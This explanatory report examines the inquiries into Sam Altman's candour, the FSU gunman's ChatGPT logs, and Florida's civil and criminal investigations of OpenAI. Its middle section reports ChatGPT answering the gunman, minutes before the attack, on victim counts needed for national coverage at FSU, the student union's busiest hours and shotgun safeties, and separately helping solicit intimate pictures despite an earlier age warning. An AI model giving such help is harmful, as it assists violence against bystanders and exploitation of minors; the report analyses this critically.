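WilmerHale, the firm OpenAI hired to investigate the firing, began work in December 2023. It interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. When the review ended in March 2024, the board said it had full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. Because the lawyers reported orally, the public has to rely on the summary OpenAI released.

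According to the summary, a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his firing. The directors acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to address their concerns. They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Altman's supporters can reasonably cite that last finding. If he had told the directors serious lies, the lawyers would presumably have said that he had to go. But a board can have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. Readers can't tell from the summary what conduct would have "mandated" removal, or whether Altman had been candid, which was the question the firing had raised.

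WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's announcement, which called Altman "not consistently candid", accurately gave the directors' reasons. This means the directors were sincere, though they could have been mistaken. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

The summary also says that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This and the profile's several stories about safety approvals could both be true. A director might have no particular fear of GPT-4 and still object to being told, wrongly, that a safety panel had approved it. The directors' complaint was about statements to the board itself, which the summary's list leaves out.

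Helen Toner, one of those directors, made the complaint publicly about two months later. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented events at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors did not hear in advance about key decisions, such as the launch of ChatGPT.

### Altman and his accusers under oath

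The other test was a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose as a nonprofit and enriched themselves. The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the trial to attack Altman's credibility. Tech Brew reported that their lead lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to raise the New Yorker profile.

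The court heard from four people who had been on the board or in senior management:

- Toner said that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and that it concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also described "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths", according to The Ringer (2026).
- Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired him, spoke of "a toxic culture of lying".
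- Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said that he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described checking what Altman had told her about the safety process for one of OpenAI's GPT models. She asked Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board, according to TechYes.

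Murati's testimony matters most for the profile because she seems to be describing the episode in Sutskever's memos in which the general counsel contradicted Altman. The profile took the story secondhand from a memo, but Murati, who had checked Altman's claim herself, told it in court under oath.

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and after a pause Altman answered, "I think so." Molo then asked whether he always told the truth and whether he had misled people he worked with. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman avoided direct answers before saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo listed the witnesses who had called him dishonest, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but disagreed. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to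 deceive the board," he said, according to KEYT.

That last denial concerns Altman's intention and does not rule out that the directors came away with a false picture.

Molo had two items that did not depend on anyone's recollection. One was Altman's 2023 testimony to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. He did not mention his indirect interest through another company he had invested in. The statement may have been true in that he owned no shares directly, but a senator who wanted to know whether he stood to gain from OpenAI's success would have been misinformed. The other was his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate.

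The other item was a message that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Altman in 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would run a for-profit arm. They wrote that they did not trust his judgements during the negotiations, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Brockman and Sutskever questioned his motives and judgement but did not accuse him of lying. The message is still good evidence, because neither of them had a competing company in 2017, and Brockman remained Altman's close ally and was his co-defendant nine years later.

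### What the jury decided

On Monday 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she immediately accepted the finding and dismissed the case, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal and called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge".

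The verdict is almost no evidence of whether Altman is truthful, because the jurors decided that Musk had missed the time limit for suing and so did not need to decide whether anyone had betrayed the nonprofit. That limit depends on when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff for a rival business should count against him. Even a verdict on the merits would have been about the use of a charity's assets, so jurors could have found for Altman while disbelieving him on several points, or found him honest but in breach of a duty.

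The finding that Musk knew enough to sue years before he did slightly supports Altman's testimony that he kept Musk informed of OpenAI's plans until Musk formed a competing company. But the finding is equally consistent with Musk having learned of the plans from someone else.

### Rivals, former directors and documents

Altman's defenders have a serious argument that his accusers may be biased. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati have all gone on to found AI companies. Toner and McCauley do not compete with him, but they lost their board seats when he came back, and if he was honest with them, they nearly destroyed OpenAI over a misunderstanding. All five therefore have some reason to remember him as a liar. They are also describing events from years ago, after concluding that he had a pattern of dishonesty, which makes it easy to recall the conversations that fit and forget the ones in which he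 was straightforward. Readers also cannot tell how many of the unnamed sources, whose accounts NonZero Newsletter calls "tons of anonymous attestations", belong to the same circle of friends.

Altman's supporters can also point out that hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless the board rehired him (Goldman, 2024). Investors wanted him back too, and the new directors endorsed him unanimously after hearing WilmerHale's findings.

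The support from staff and investors is weaker evidence on the narrow question of Altman's honesty. Many of his backers in November 2023 did not know what the complaints were, and many had money at stake in the company's survival. Sutskever signed the letter even though he had written the memo and never said he had changed his mind about its contents, so a signature did not necessarily mean that the signer thought Altman was honest. Goldman also reports that, within six months, several prominent insiders had left and were accusing OpenAI of abandoning its principles. The new board's endorsement deserves more weight, because at least some of those directors had heard the lawyers' findings, but they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

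The point about memory is easier to answer, because Sutskever and Brockman's message dates from 2017, and the notes and memos behind the profile also date from close to the events they describe. Toner, who has no AI company to promote, gave much the same account in 2024 and again under oath in 2026. Several senior people who worked closely with Altman concluded that they could not rely on what he told them, and they have now said so under their own names. After the trial, it is hard to maintain that the profile's picture of him rests on anonymous gossip or competitors' spite.

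It is harder to show that Altman knew his statements were false. Murati's story comes closest, because it involves a specific statement and someone who could correct it. Kwon also has no obvious motive to hurt Altman, since he still worked for him in 2026, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer. But in court Murati called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment", which is much milder than "lying" and would also describe an honest mistake.

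## What did ChatGPT tell the accused Florida State gunman?

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two men at the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The victims were Robert Morales, 57, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, 45, a regional vice-president of Aramark, a food-service company that supplied the university. Police shot the suspect, a 20-year-old student named Phoenix Ikner, in the jaw within three minutes of the first shots and arrested him. A year later, his conversations with ChatGPT prompted Florida's investigation of OpenAI.

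### The shooting and the criminal case

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI. She alleges that Ikner reached a campus parking garage at about 11 a.m., stayed in or near his car for most of an hour, and then drove to a service road beside the student union. According to her complaint, he first tried to use a shotgun, which did not fire, then went back to the car for a Glock handgun and shot people on the lawn and inside the building.

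Most accounts, including the Florida Attorney General's complaint, put the number of injured at six. Joshi and some reporters say five. WKMG ClickOrlando, an Orlando television station, gives five in *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) and six in *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026), and neither report explains the difference. The lower figure may leave out someone who was hurt while escaping rather than shot, but that is a guess.

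Ikner has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to WTOP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025). The attempted murder counts can outnumber the injured because a shot that misses can still be an attempt. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The trial was first set for November 2025, then March 2026, and then October 2026, after Ikner's public defender withdrew over a conflict of interest and new lawyers took over. WKMG ClickOrlando reported that in May 2026 he appeared before a judge in person for the first time, and his lawyer asked for more time. The trial is now set for June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, so no jury has heard the ChatGPT evidence yet.

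### How the logs became public

In a court filing dated 31 July 2025, prosecutors listed more than 270 OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits. The State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, gave the chat logs to WCTV, the station that broke the story, and to the news site Florida Phoenix. WKMG ClickOrlando obtained them through a public records request. WCTV's report appears in WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. Florida Phoenix's report, republished by Orlando Weekly, is the most detailed of the three.

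The logs contain more than 13,000 messages, about thirty a day, from March 2024 to the morning of the shooting. Ikner asked about homework, haircuts, weight loss, video games and how to talk to women, and he uploaded pictures of himself to ask whether he looked fat. The messages that now interest lawyers are a tiny part of the logs, and the public knows them mainly through passages that journalists and lawyers picked out. Unlike the journalists, the plaintiffs have a stake in the outcome, but their complaints also quote some of ChatGPT's answers at length. Where the same answer appears in both the news reports and the complaints, the wording matches closely.

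It is not publicly known which model Ikner was using. Madison Askins, who was injured in the attack and is also suing, criticises OpenAI's GPT-4o at length, but her complaint (Askins, 2026, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*) refers only to "ChatGPT models" when it describes Ikner's conversations. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, so it can't have written the earliest answers, but it may well have written many of the later ones. The best-known case of sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user) is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being "overly flattering or agreeable". Ikner can't have been using that version, because it came out about a week after the shooting.

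### Extremism, terrorism and suicide

Ikner asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people when he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Nearly a year before the shooting he wrote, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" He told ChatGPT that he hated Israel and identified with fascists, and he repeatedly brought up what would have happened if Germany had won the Second World War. WKMG ClickOrlando reported that in March 2025 he asked what terrorism is, how it relates to mass shootings, and whether the gunmen at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech counted as terrorists.

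Police1 cites WCTV's finding that the conversations did not turn to violence until days before the attack. That can't be right if it includes violence by other people, which Ikner had been asking about for a year. The finding fits the reported messages better if it means violence he might commit himself.

The reporters quote few of ChatGPT's answers on these subjects. Joshi alleges that it told Ikner the Columbine killers were not terrorists "per se", which is arguable, depending on how one defines terrorism. Her much more serious allegation is that ChatGPT "helped convince him that violent acts can be required to bring about change". So far the only source for this is her pleading, and her account of the conversations quotes no message in which ChatGPT did so.

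The evidence is better on suicide, which Ikner had been bringing up since March 2024. ChatGPT told him that it could not diagnose him, explained the symptoms of depression and suggested a counsellor. WCTV found at least one message that gave him the national suicide hotline number, and Joshi counts two, although Ikner asked numerous questions. She argues that ChatGPT too often answered with statistics and never connected his despair with his other interests. The logs do show ChatGPT alternating between expressing concern for Ikner and giving the sort of clinical information a web page might contain, but it sometimes pointed him towards help.

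### What makes a shooting national news

On the night before the attack, Ikner told ChatGPT that God had abandoned him. The next morning he asked, "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?"

ChatGPT treated the question as a request for a prediction. The long answer that Askins quotes described a campus lockdown, live television coverage, condolences from the president, vigils and an argument about gun laws. It ended with an offer to explain what would happen in Florida or how students and staff might feel. Ikner then asked when the last school shooting had been. ChatGPT replied that there had been one two days earlier, and suggested that it had attracted little attention because nobody had died.

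At 9:27 a.m. Ikner asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. ChatGPT gave a rough number of deaths and listed circumstances in which fewer would be enough, including an attack at a major college and one by a student. About a minute later he wrote, "what about 3 plus at fsu[?]" ChatGPT answered that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage" and cited a 2014 shooting at the university's library as an example. Orlando Weekly quotes this exchange from the logs, and Askins gives the same answer at greater length, so there is little doubt about the wording.

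Accounts differ on what the messages show. In its lawsuit, Florida alleges that Ikner asked "how many people he'd need to kill to become notorious". That is a reasonable guess at what he wanted to know, but he didn't type that, and he didn't tell ChatGPT that he meant to kill anyone. Joshi calls the answer "advice" and "recommendations". In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) objects that it was the kind of neutral information that a researcher, a media critic or someone working to prevent gun violence might want.

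Brown is right about the first answer, which describes how news organisations behave and recommends nothing. His defence is much weaker for the second. By then Ikner had linked a specific victim count to a particular university, minutes after asking how the country would react to a shooting there. ChatGPT still answered as if the subject were media coverage.

### The student union

Ikner also asked that morning whether Florida has a maximum-security prison and whether most school shooters are convicted. ChatGPT told him the state has "quite a few" such prisons. These questions would be natural for someone imagining his own arrest, though someone merely curious about school shootings might ask them too.

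He also asked when the FSU student union is busiest. ChatGPT answered weekday lunchtimes, gave a range of hours, and added that Friday evenings were lively too. The attack began within the lunchtime hours. Florida's complaint quotes only the part about Friday evenings, although the shooting took place on a Thursday and the lunchtime part would help the state's case more.

Uthmeier went further at a news conference in April 2026, saying that ChatGPT had advised on "where on campus would be the place to encounter a higher population", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026). An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) attributes a similar claim to "prosecutors". In the exchange reporters have published, Ikner named the building himself and asked only about the time. Uthmeier may have been referring to another message,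 but the published one does not show ChatGPT choosing the target.

Jack Campbell, the State Attorney whose office is prosecuting Ikner, has been more careful. He confirmed to WPTV that there is evidence concerning ChatGPT but said he would not comment on it outside the courtroom. He added that a suspect's conversations with an AI often reveal what they were doing and thinking. Prosecutors can use the logs as evidence of Ikner's state of mind without claiming that ChatGPT caused the shooting.

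### Guns and ammunition

Joshi alleges that Ikner had uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns and ammunition, and that ChatGPT identified a Glock handgun and a Remington shotgun. Police have said that one of the weapons they recovered was her former service weapon. According to the logs, Ikner asked on the morning of the attack how to operate both kinds of gun and how their safeties worked, and ChatGPT gave him detailed answers.

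He also asked about using one gun's ammunition in the other. ChatGPT warned him that this would be dangerous. Joshi alleges that it then mentioned a product that might make the combination possible. Florida makes the same allegation but cites Joshi's complaint, so its lawsuit is not a second source for the claim.

At one point ChatGPT asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and then offered to recommend a suitable firearm or ammunition. It seems to have asked so that it could give a better answer, whereas a cautious gun dealer might ask the same thing before deciding whether to help. Orlando Weekly does not report a reply from Ikner.

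Uthmeier says that ChatGPT advised the gunman on what type of gun to use and whether it would be useful at short range. Joshi and Askins also allege conversations about how deadly particular weapons and wounds are. Neither they nor the three news reports based on the logs quote these conversations, though the exact wording will be important. If the descriptions are accurate, these answers would be among the most troubling, because they would concern injuring people and not just handling a gun.

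Ikner sent his last message at 11:54 a.m., three minutes before the shooting. He asked how to take the safety off the shotgun, and ChatGPT explained, offering to tailor the answer if he had a different model. Some accounts, including WTXL's, put the question about the student union last. The order given by WCTV and the Florida Phoenix is more likely to be right, because both compared the messages with the time of the attack and the Phoenix gives the minute the shotgun question arrived.

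Florida's complaint describes this last exchange differently, alleging that minutes before the attack ChatGPT explained how to operate the Glock "that would go on to be used in killing Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba". The reporters who read the logs say the answer ChatGPT gave three minutes before the first shots was about the shotgun, which according to Joshi never fired. ChatGPT had explained the Glock earlier that morning.

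### Would a search engine have made a difference?

OpenAI says ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly across public sources" and did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, repeated this when Joshi sued in May 2026. The company also says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police.

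Most of the individual facts were available from public sources. Manufacturers publish instructions for their guns. Ikner was a student at FSU, and the union, which Caputo calls the university's busiest building, has food and shops, so he would have known that it fills up at lunchtime. Askins writes that without ChatGPT, Ikner "would have been unable" to carry out the attack. Brown thinks that idea is silly, and on the published evidence Brown has much the stronger argument. Ikner had access to the guns and already knew the campus, and the final set of instructions concerned a weapon that reportedly failed.

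The answer about "3 plus at fsu" is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement. A search would have turned up coverage of the 2014 library shooting, and Ikner could have drawn his own conclusion from it. Instead, ChatGPT drew the conclusion for him by answering yes about a hypothetical attack he had just described. Keller Postman (2026), the law firm acting for Florida, makes this point more generally, contrasting ChatGPT with "static content available elsewhere on the internet". The firm is arguing for its client, but the distinction is real, because ChatGPT wrote a prediction in reply to one person's question rather than repeating a fact already on a web page.

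It is much harder to say whether the answer changed what Ikner did. If he wanted attention, being told that he would get it could have strengthened his resolve. Joshi alleges more broadly that ChatGPT's friendliness over many months "emboldened" him. That is possible, and search results would be less likely to have that effect. But someone who asks about three or more victims at his own university may already have made up his mind. The logs can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

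The plaintiffs also base an argument on the sequence of questions. A librarian who helped with one of them would have no reason for alarm, but ChatGPT received them all. Joshi claims that together they would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning to hurt people. Brown doubts the comparison is fair, because the questions may have been spread over separate conversations and nobody has shown that ChatGPT had access to the earlier ones when it answered the later ones.

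The evidence about ChatGPT's memory is mixed. Florida notes that since 2024 ChatGPT has had a memory feature, on by default, that lets it draw on past conversations. Joshi reports that a few days before the shooting ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. But although ChatGPT had told him that his online contact with a 15-year-old Italian girl was illegal, in March 2025 it helped him word a request for intimate pictures from an Italian girlfriend. The Florida Phoenix concluded that it had either forgotten her age or taken her for someone else. That was a serious failure in itself, and it suggests that ChatGPT did not always use facts that were in the logs.

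Brown's objection is strong if a year of remarks about McVeigh, loneliness and video games was supposed to raise the alarm, since plenty of unhappy people have such conversations and never hurt anyone. It is much weaker for the final morning, when Ikner asked about victims, the student union and the guns within about two and a half hours. He asked the two questions about numbers of victims a minute apart. That combination was alarming even without the 2024 conversations. Hindsight can still make the questions look more alarming than they were, since a student who was afraid of a shooting might also ask what would happen if there were one at FSU. But that student would be less likely to then ask how many victims would make the news and how to take the safety off a shotgun.

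Google could have received the same series of queries and can keep a signed-in user's history, so receiving them all does not by itself set ChatGPT apart. The larger difference is that ChatGPT wrote each answer to suit the question and invited Ikner to continue, which gave it repeated opportunities to stop or to challenge him. Whether OpenAI should have noticed is a separate question. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has told a federal court it could not have known what he planned.

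Brown argues that a motivated criminal won't give up just because a chatbot refuses to answer. That is probably true of the questions about guns and about when the student union is busiest, since Ikner would still have had the same weapons and could have used a search engine. A warning to the police might have done more than a refusal, because he asked about "3 plus at fsu" roughly two and a half hours before the shooting began, and by Joshi's account he spent most of the last hour in a campus parking garage.

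## What did Florida set out to investigate?

James Uthmeier announced a broad inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, eight days before the first anniversary of the shooting. On 21 April he opened a criminal investigation into whether the company shares the blame for the two deaths, while the broad inquiry continued.

### The announcement of 9 April

In a video on X, Uthmeier said that ChatGPT "may have likely been used to assist the murderer", Caputo reported. He was less cautious in his written post, where he said that OpenAI's activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting", according to Fabbro.

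Besides the shooting, Uthmeier linked ChatGPT to child sexual abuse material and to self-harm and suicide among minors. His fourth ground was national security. Jacksonville Today's *Florida’s attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026) reports his claim that China's government could use OpenAI's data to harm the United States. This is the least supported of the four grounds, because reports of the announcement mention no incident behind it. The demands that prosecutors published later in April don't address national security either.

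Uthmeier said that subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony) were "forthcoming", but he did not say what they would cover, according to WFSU's *Florida AG Uthmeier announces investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). His office would not say whether the inquiry was civil or criminal. Within days, Bloomberg Law reported that the state's data privacy unit was handling the matter, according to eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* (2026), which suggested that the inquiry involved consumer protection law. By 21 April, reporters were calling it a civil investigation.

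OpenAI said it would cooperate. The day before Uthmeier's announcement, it had published a framework for preventing the sexual exploitation of children with AI, which it had worked on with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and a task force of the Attorney General Alliance. In the framework, OpenAI asked states to update their laws to cover abuse images made with AI. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had signed a bill on 1 April that did much the same. Uthmeier's complaint was instead about what ChatGPT had allegedly helped people do.

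### The criminal investigation

At a news conference in Tampa on 21 April, Uthmeier said that the Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. That office is part of his own and prosecutes crimes that cross local court boundaries. It is separate from the State Attorney's office that is prosecuting Phoenix Ikner.

Uthmeier said that his prosecutors had initially reviewed Ikner's chat logs and told him that if a person had been on the other end of the conversation, "we would be charging them with murder". The theory is that ChatGPT's answers would count as aiding and abetting if a human had given them. Uthmeier accepted that ChatGPT is not a person and that he was entering "uncharted territory", and he did not say that OpenAI was guilty. He wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what" (WYSU, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over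 FSU shooting*, 2026), and whether people at the company had foreseen such events and carried on for profit.

According to *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* (Caputo, 2026), this appears to be the first criminal investigation of OpenAI. Uthmeier attributed it to the review of the logs, but those had been exhibits in Ikner's case for almost nine months. By April 2026, journalists had published parts of them and the dead men's relatives had begun demanding action. Uthmeier reportedly escalated the investigation partly at the request of Robert Morales's family (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

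### What the subpoenas demanded

The Florida Attorney General's Office published a list of what it wanted from OpenAI:

- All policies and internal training materials from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, on cooperating with the police, and on reporting past, present or future crimes. If a policy had changed, OpenAI had to supply each version and the date of the change.
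- A chart of the company's executives, directors, department heads and senior managers, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT with their titles or roles. OpenAI had to provide these for three dates: 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025.
- Everything the company had released publicly about the shooting, including press releases and interviews.

OpenAI had ten days to respond. The deadline was 1 May, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT after accused FSU shooter’s bot*.

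The dates run from Ikner's first ChatGPT messages to the day of the shooting. Prosecutors also asked for policies from the following year, which could show what OpenAI changed after it learned about him. Any changes would be interesting but would not prove that OpenAI had broken the law, since a company can tighten its rules after a tragedy even if its earlier rules were legal.

Caputo describes the demands a little differently, as two subpoenas, one for the names of the people who designed and enforced OpenAI's policies and the other for all of Ikner's account information. The published list does not mention Ikner's account. Uthmeier's office may have left that demand out of its announcement, or Uthmeier may have been describing a subpoena that his staff had not yet sent. The account data might show which model answered Ikner and whether ChatGPT could draw on his earlier conversations, neither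 of which is clear from the published logs.

Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier would decide on the company's criminal liability based on what the subpoenas turned up in its policies and training materials. I doubt those documents could be enough. They could show that OpenAI had no rule for telling the police about a user like Ikner, or that it had a rule and ignored it. But evidence of what particular employees knew is more likely to be in emails, test results and reports of earlier incidents, and the published list of requested documents includes none of these. This looks like a first round of requests, meant to help prosecutors decide whom to question and what to request next.

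### Why run two investigations?

Civil and criminal investigations can both start with subpoenas for documents and testimony. For the civil inquiry, Florida could use its main consumer protection law, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), which lets the attorney general demand evidence before suing anyone. Criminal investigators also have stronger tools. If they show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, they can get a warrant and search for it themselves instead of waiting for the company to hand it over. They can also present evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges.

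The larger differences between civil and criminal cases come at trial. The state generally has to show that its claims are more likely true than not in a civil case, but it has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt in a criminal one. If Florida wins a civil case, a court can order OpenAI to pay money and change how it designs or advertises ChatGPT. A criminal conviction could bring a fine for the company and possibly prison for any employee whom a jury found personally guilty.

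Florida has good reasons to want both a civil and a criminal investigation. Much of what Uthmeier complained about on 9 April, such as the effect of ChatGPT on children, may be unlawful under consumer law without being a crime. A civil court can also order a company to change a product that people are still using, whereas a prosecution would mostly be about what happened in April 2025. If prosecutors decide they can't prove a crime, the civil case can continue. The criminal investigation puts pressure on individuals in a way that a fine paid by a very rich company does not.

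Pursuing the civil and criminal cases at the same time could hinder the civil one. Anything OpenAI's employees say in the civil case could help prosecutors, so their lawyers may tell them to say as little as possible. Individuals can also refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. The company can't withhold its own records on those grounds, but it can ask a judge to pause the civil case until the criminal one is over.

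On the public evidence, a civil case would be much easier to prove than a criminal one. A jury might well think it careless to build a chatbot that would tell a user how much news coverage three or more victims at his own university would attract. But that carelessness would fall far short of proving, beyond a reasonable doubt, that someone at OpenAI committed a crime.

### The politics in Florida

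Uthmeier had not been elected attorney general when he opened the investigation. DeSantis appointed him after sending his predecessor, Ashley Moody, to the US Senate, and Uthmeier was running for election in November 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Both men are Republicans.

DeSantis was trying to pass what he called an "AI Bill of Rights", which would protect consumers and limit AI companies. Florida's Senate approved it early in 2026, but the House of Representatives, which Republicans also control, never gave it a committee hearing. The speaker of the House, Daniel Perez, said he preferred to leave AI rules to the federal government. President Donald Trump took the same position and had signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws, as Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over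 FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026) explains. Caputo goes further, writing that the House acted "on orders from the White House".

Uthmeier took the governor's side. In his announcement on 9 April, he asked the Legislature to protect children from AI and to "further empower" his own office. On 15 April, DeSantis (2026) issued a proclamation adding the AI bill to the agenda of a special session, in which he accused large technology companies of "dangerous and deceptive practices". Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation on 21 April, a week before the session opened.

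Perez rejected the bill on the first day, 28 April, and said the House would deal only with redrawing electoral districts, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026). The Senate passed the bill again that day. DeSantis complained that no House member had filed a version of it and said voters had elected Republicans to stand up to "the Big Tech cartel", according to WGCU (2026).

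The House's rejection of the AI bill is weak evidence of what its members thought of the shooting or of OpenAI, because Perez and DeSantis had long been feuding and the House also turned down the governor's vaccine proposals. Uthmeier did not need the House, because an attorney general can investigate under existing criminal and consumer laws.

### Political or overdue?

Payne (2026), in *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*, describes Uthmeier as "an aggressive culture warrior" who has used his office for "attention-grabbing moves", including clashes with the National Football League and Planned Parenthood. The OpenAI investigation can be seen the same way. Uthmeier announced it on social media before he had sent a subpoena, and talked about murder charges before the company had answered a subpoena. On Monday 28 September, five weeks before the election,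 he also asked a court for a temporary injunction, an order restraining OpenAI while the June lawsuit is undecided (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

Supporters think the authorities should have acted sooner. Jimmy Patronis, a Republican congressman from Florida, told WFSU that the shooting showed the harm done by Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. He said the deaths "could have been avoided". He is sponsoring a bill to repeal the law, so he too had a cause to promote. WFSU points out that courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Patronis was measured about the technology itself, saying he did not want to "throw the baby out with the bath water".

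One argument against a purely political explanation is that Uthmeier was taking a risk, because Trump had endorsed him and did not want states to regulate AI. But the risk may have been small, since Caputo describes a growing number of voters who are wary of AI, and prosecuting a company under existing law is not the same as passing a new one. A better argument is that by 12 June a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on a wide range of subjects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Because those officials were not running for office in Florida, their inquiry supports the idea that OpenAI's conduct deserved investigation, though it does not particularly support a murder theory.

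The political and legal explanations for the investigation are compatible. Ikner's messages on the morning of the shooting would justify some kind of investigation under any attorney general, and one facing an election also had a strong incentive to publicize it.

### Where the investigation stands

OpenAI had already told the police about the account it believed to be Ikner's, and its spokesperson, Kate Waters, said on 21 April 2026 that the company was continuing to cooperate. Neither OpenAI nor Uthmeier's office appears to have said publicly what the company handed over by the 1 May deadline, or whether it objected to any of the demands.

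*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the criminal investigation as "ongoing" when Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) still described an investigation under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for chatbot companies. Later that month, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (WFSU, 2026) mentioned "possible criminal charges" only as background to the civil case.

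On 3 November Uthmeier won a four-year term, beating the Democrat José Javier Rodríguez, a former state legislator (Brutus and Staletovich, 2026, *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory in Attorney General*). By early December Florida had not announced charges against OpenAI, Altman or anyone else at the company, or said that the investigation was over. Seven months without charges is weak evidence either way, because prosecutors do much of their work in secret and Florida sets no time limit for prosecuting a felony that resulted in a death.

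## Can a company be guilty of a crime because of what its chatbot said?

Under American law, a company can usually be guilty of a crime only if someone who works for it had a guilty state of mind. So far there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI had one in connection with the Florida State shooting. James Uthmeier avoids this problem by imagining a person in ChatGPT's place. He told reporters on 21 April 2026 that Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, meaning they are as guilty as the person who carries it out. He concluded that a person who had given ChatGPT's answers "would be charged with a principal in first-degree murder", Law360 reported.

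### What prosecutors would have to prove

Uthmeier was referring to section 777.011 of Florida's statutes, *Principal in first degree*. It covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime, if someone then commits or attempts it. The helper can receive the same punishment as the perpetrator and does not have to be present. Someone who advised a gunman by phone from another state could therefore be guilty of murder.

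Florida's standard jury instruction addresses the helper's intent, although neither the section nor the summary of it that the Florida Attorney General's Office published mentions it. As a 2013 decision from the Florida District Courts of Appeal shows, jurors must find that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that "was intended to and which did incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the perpetrator.

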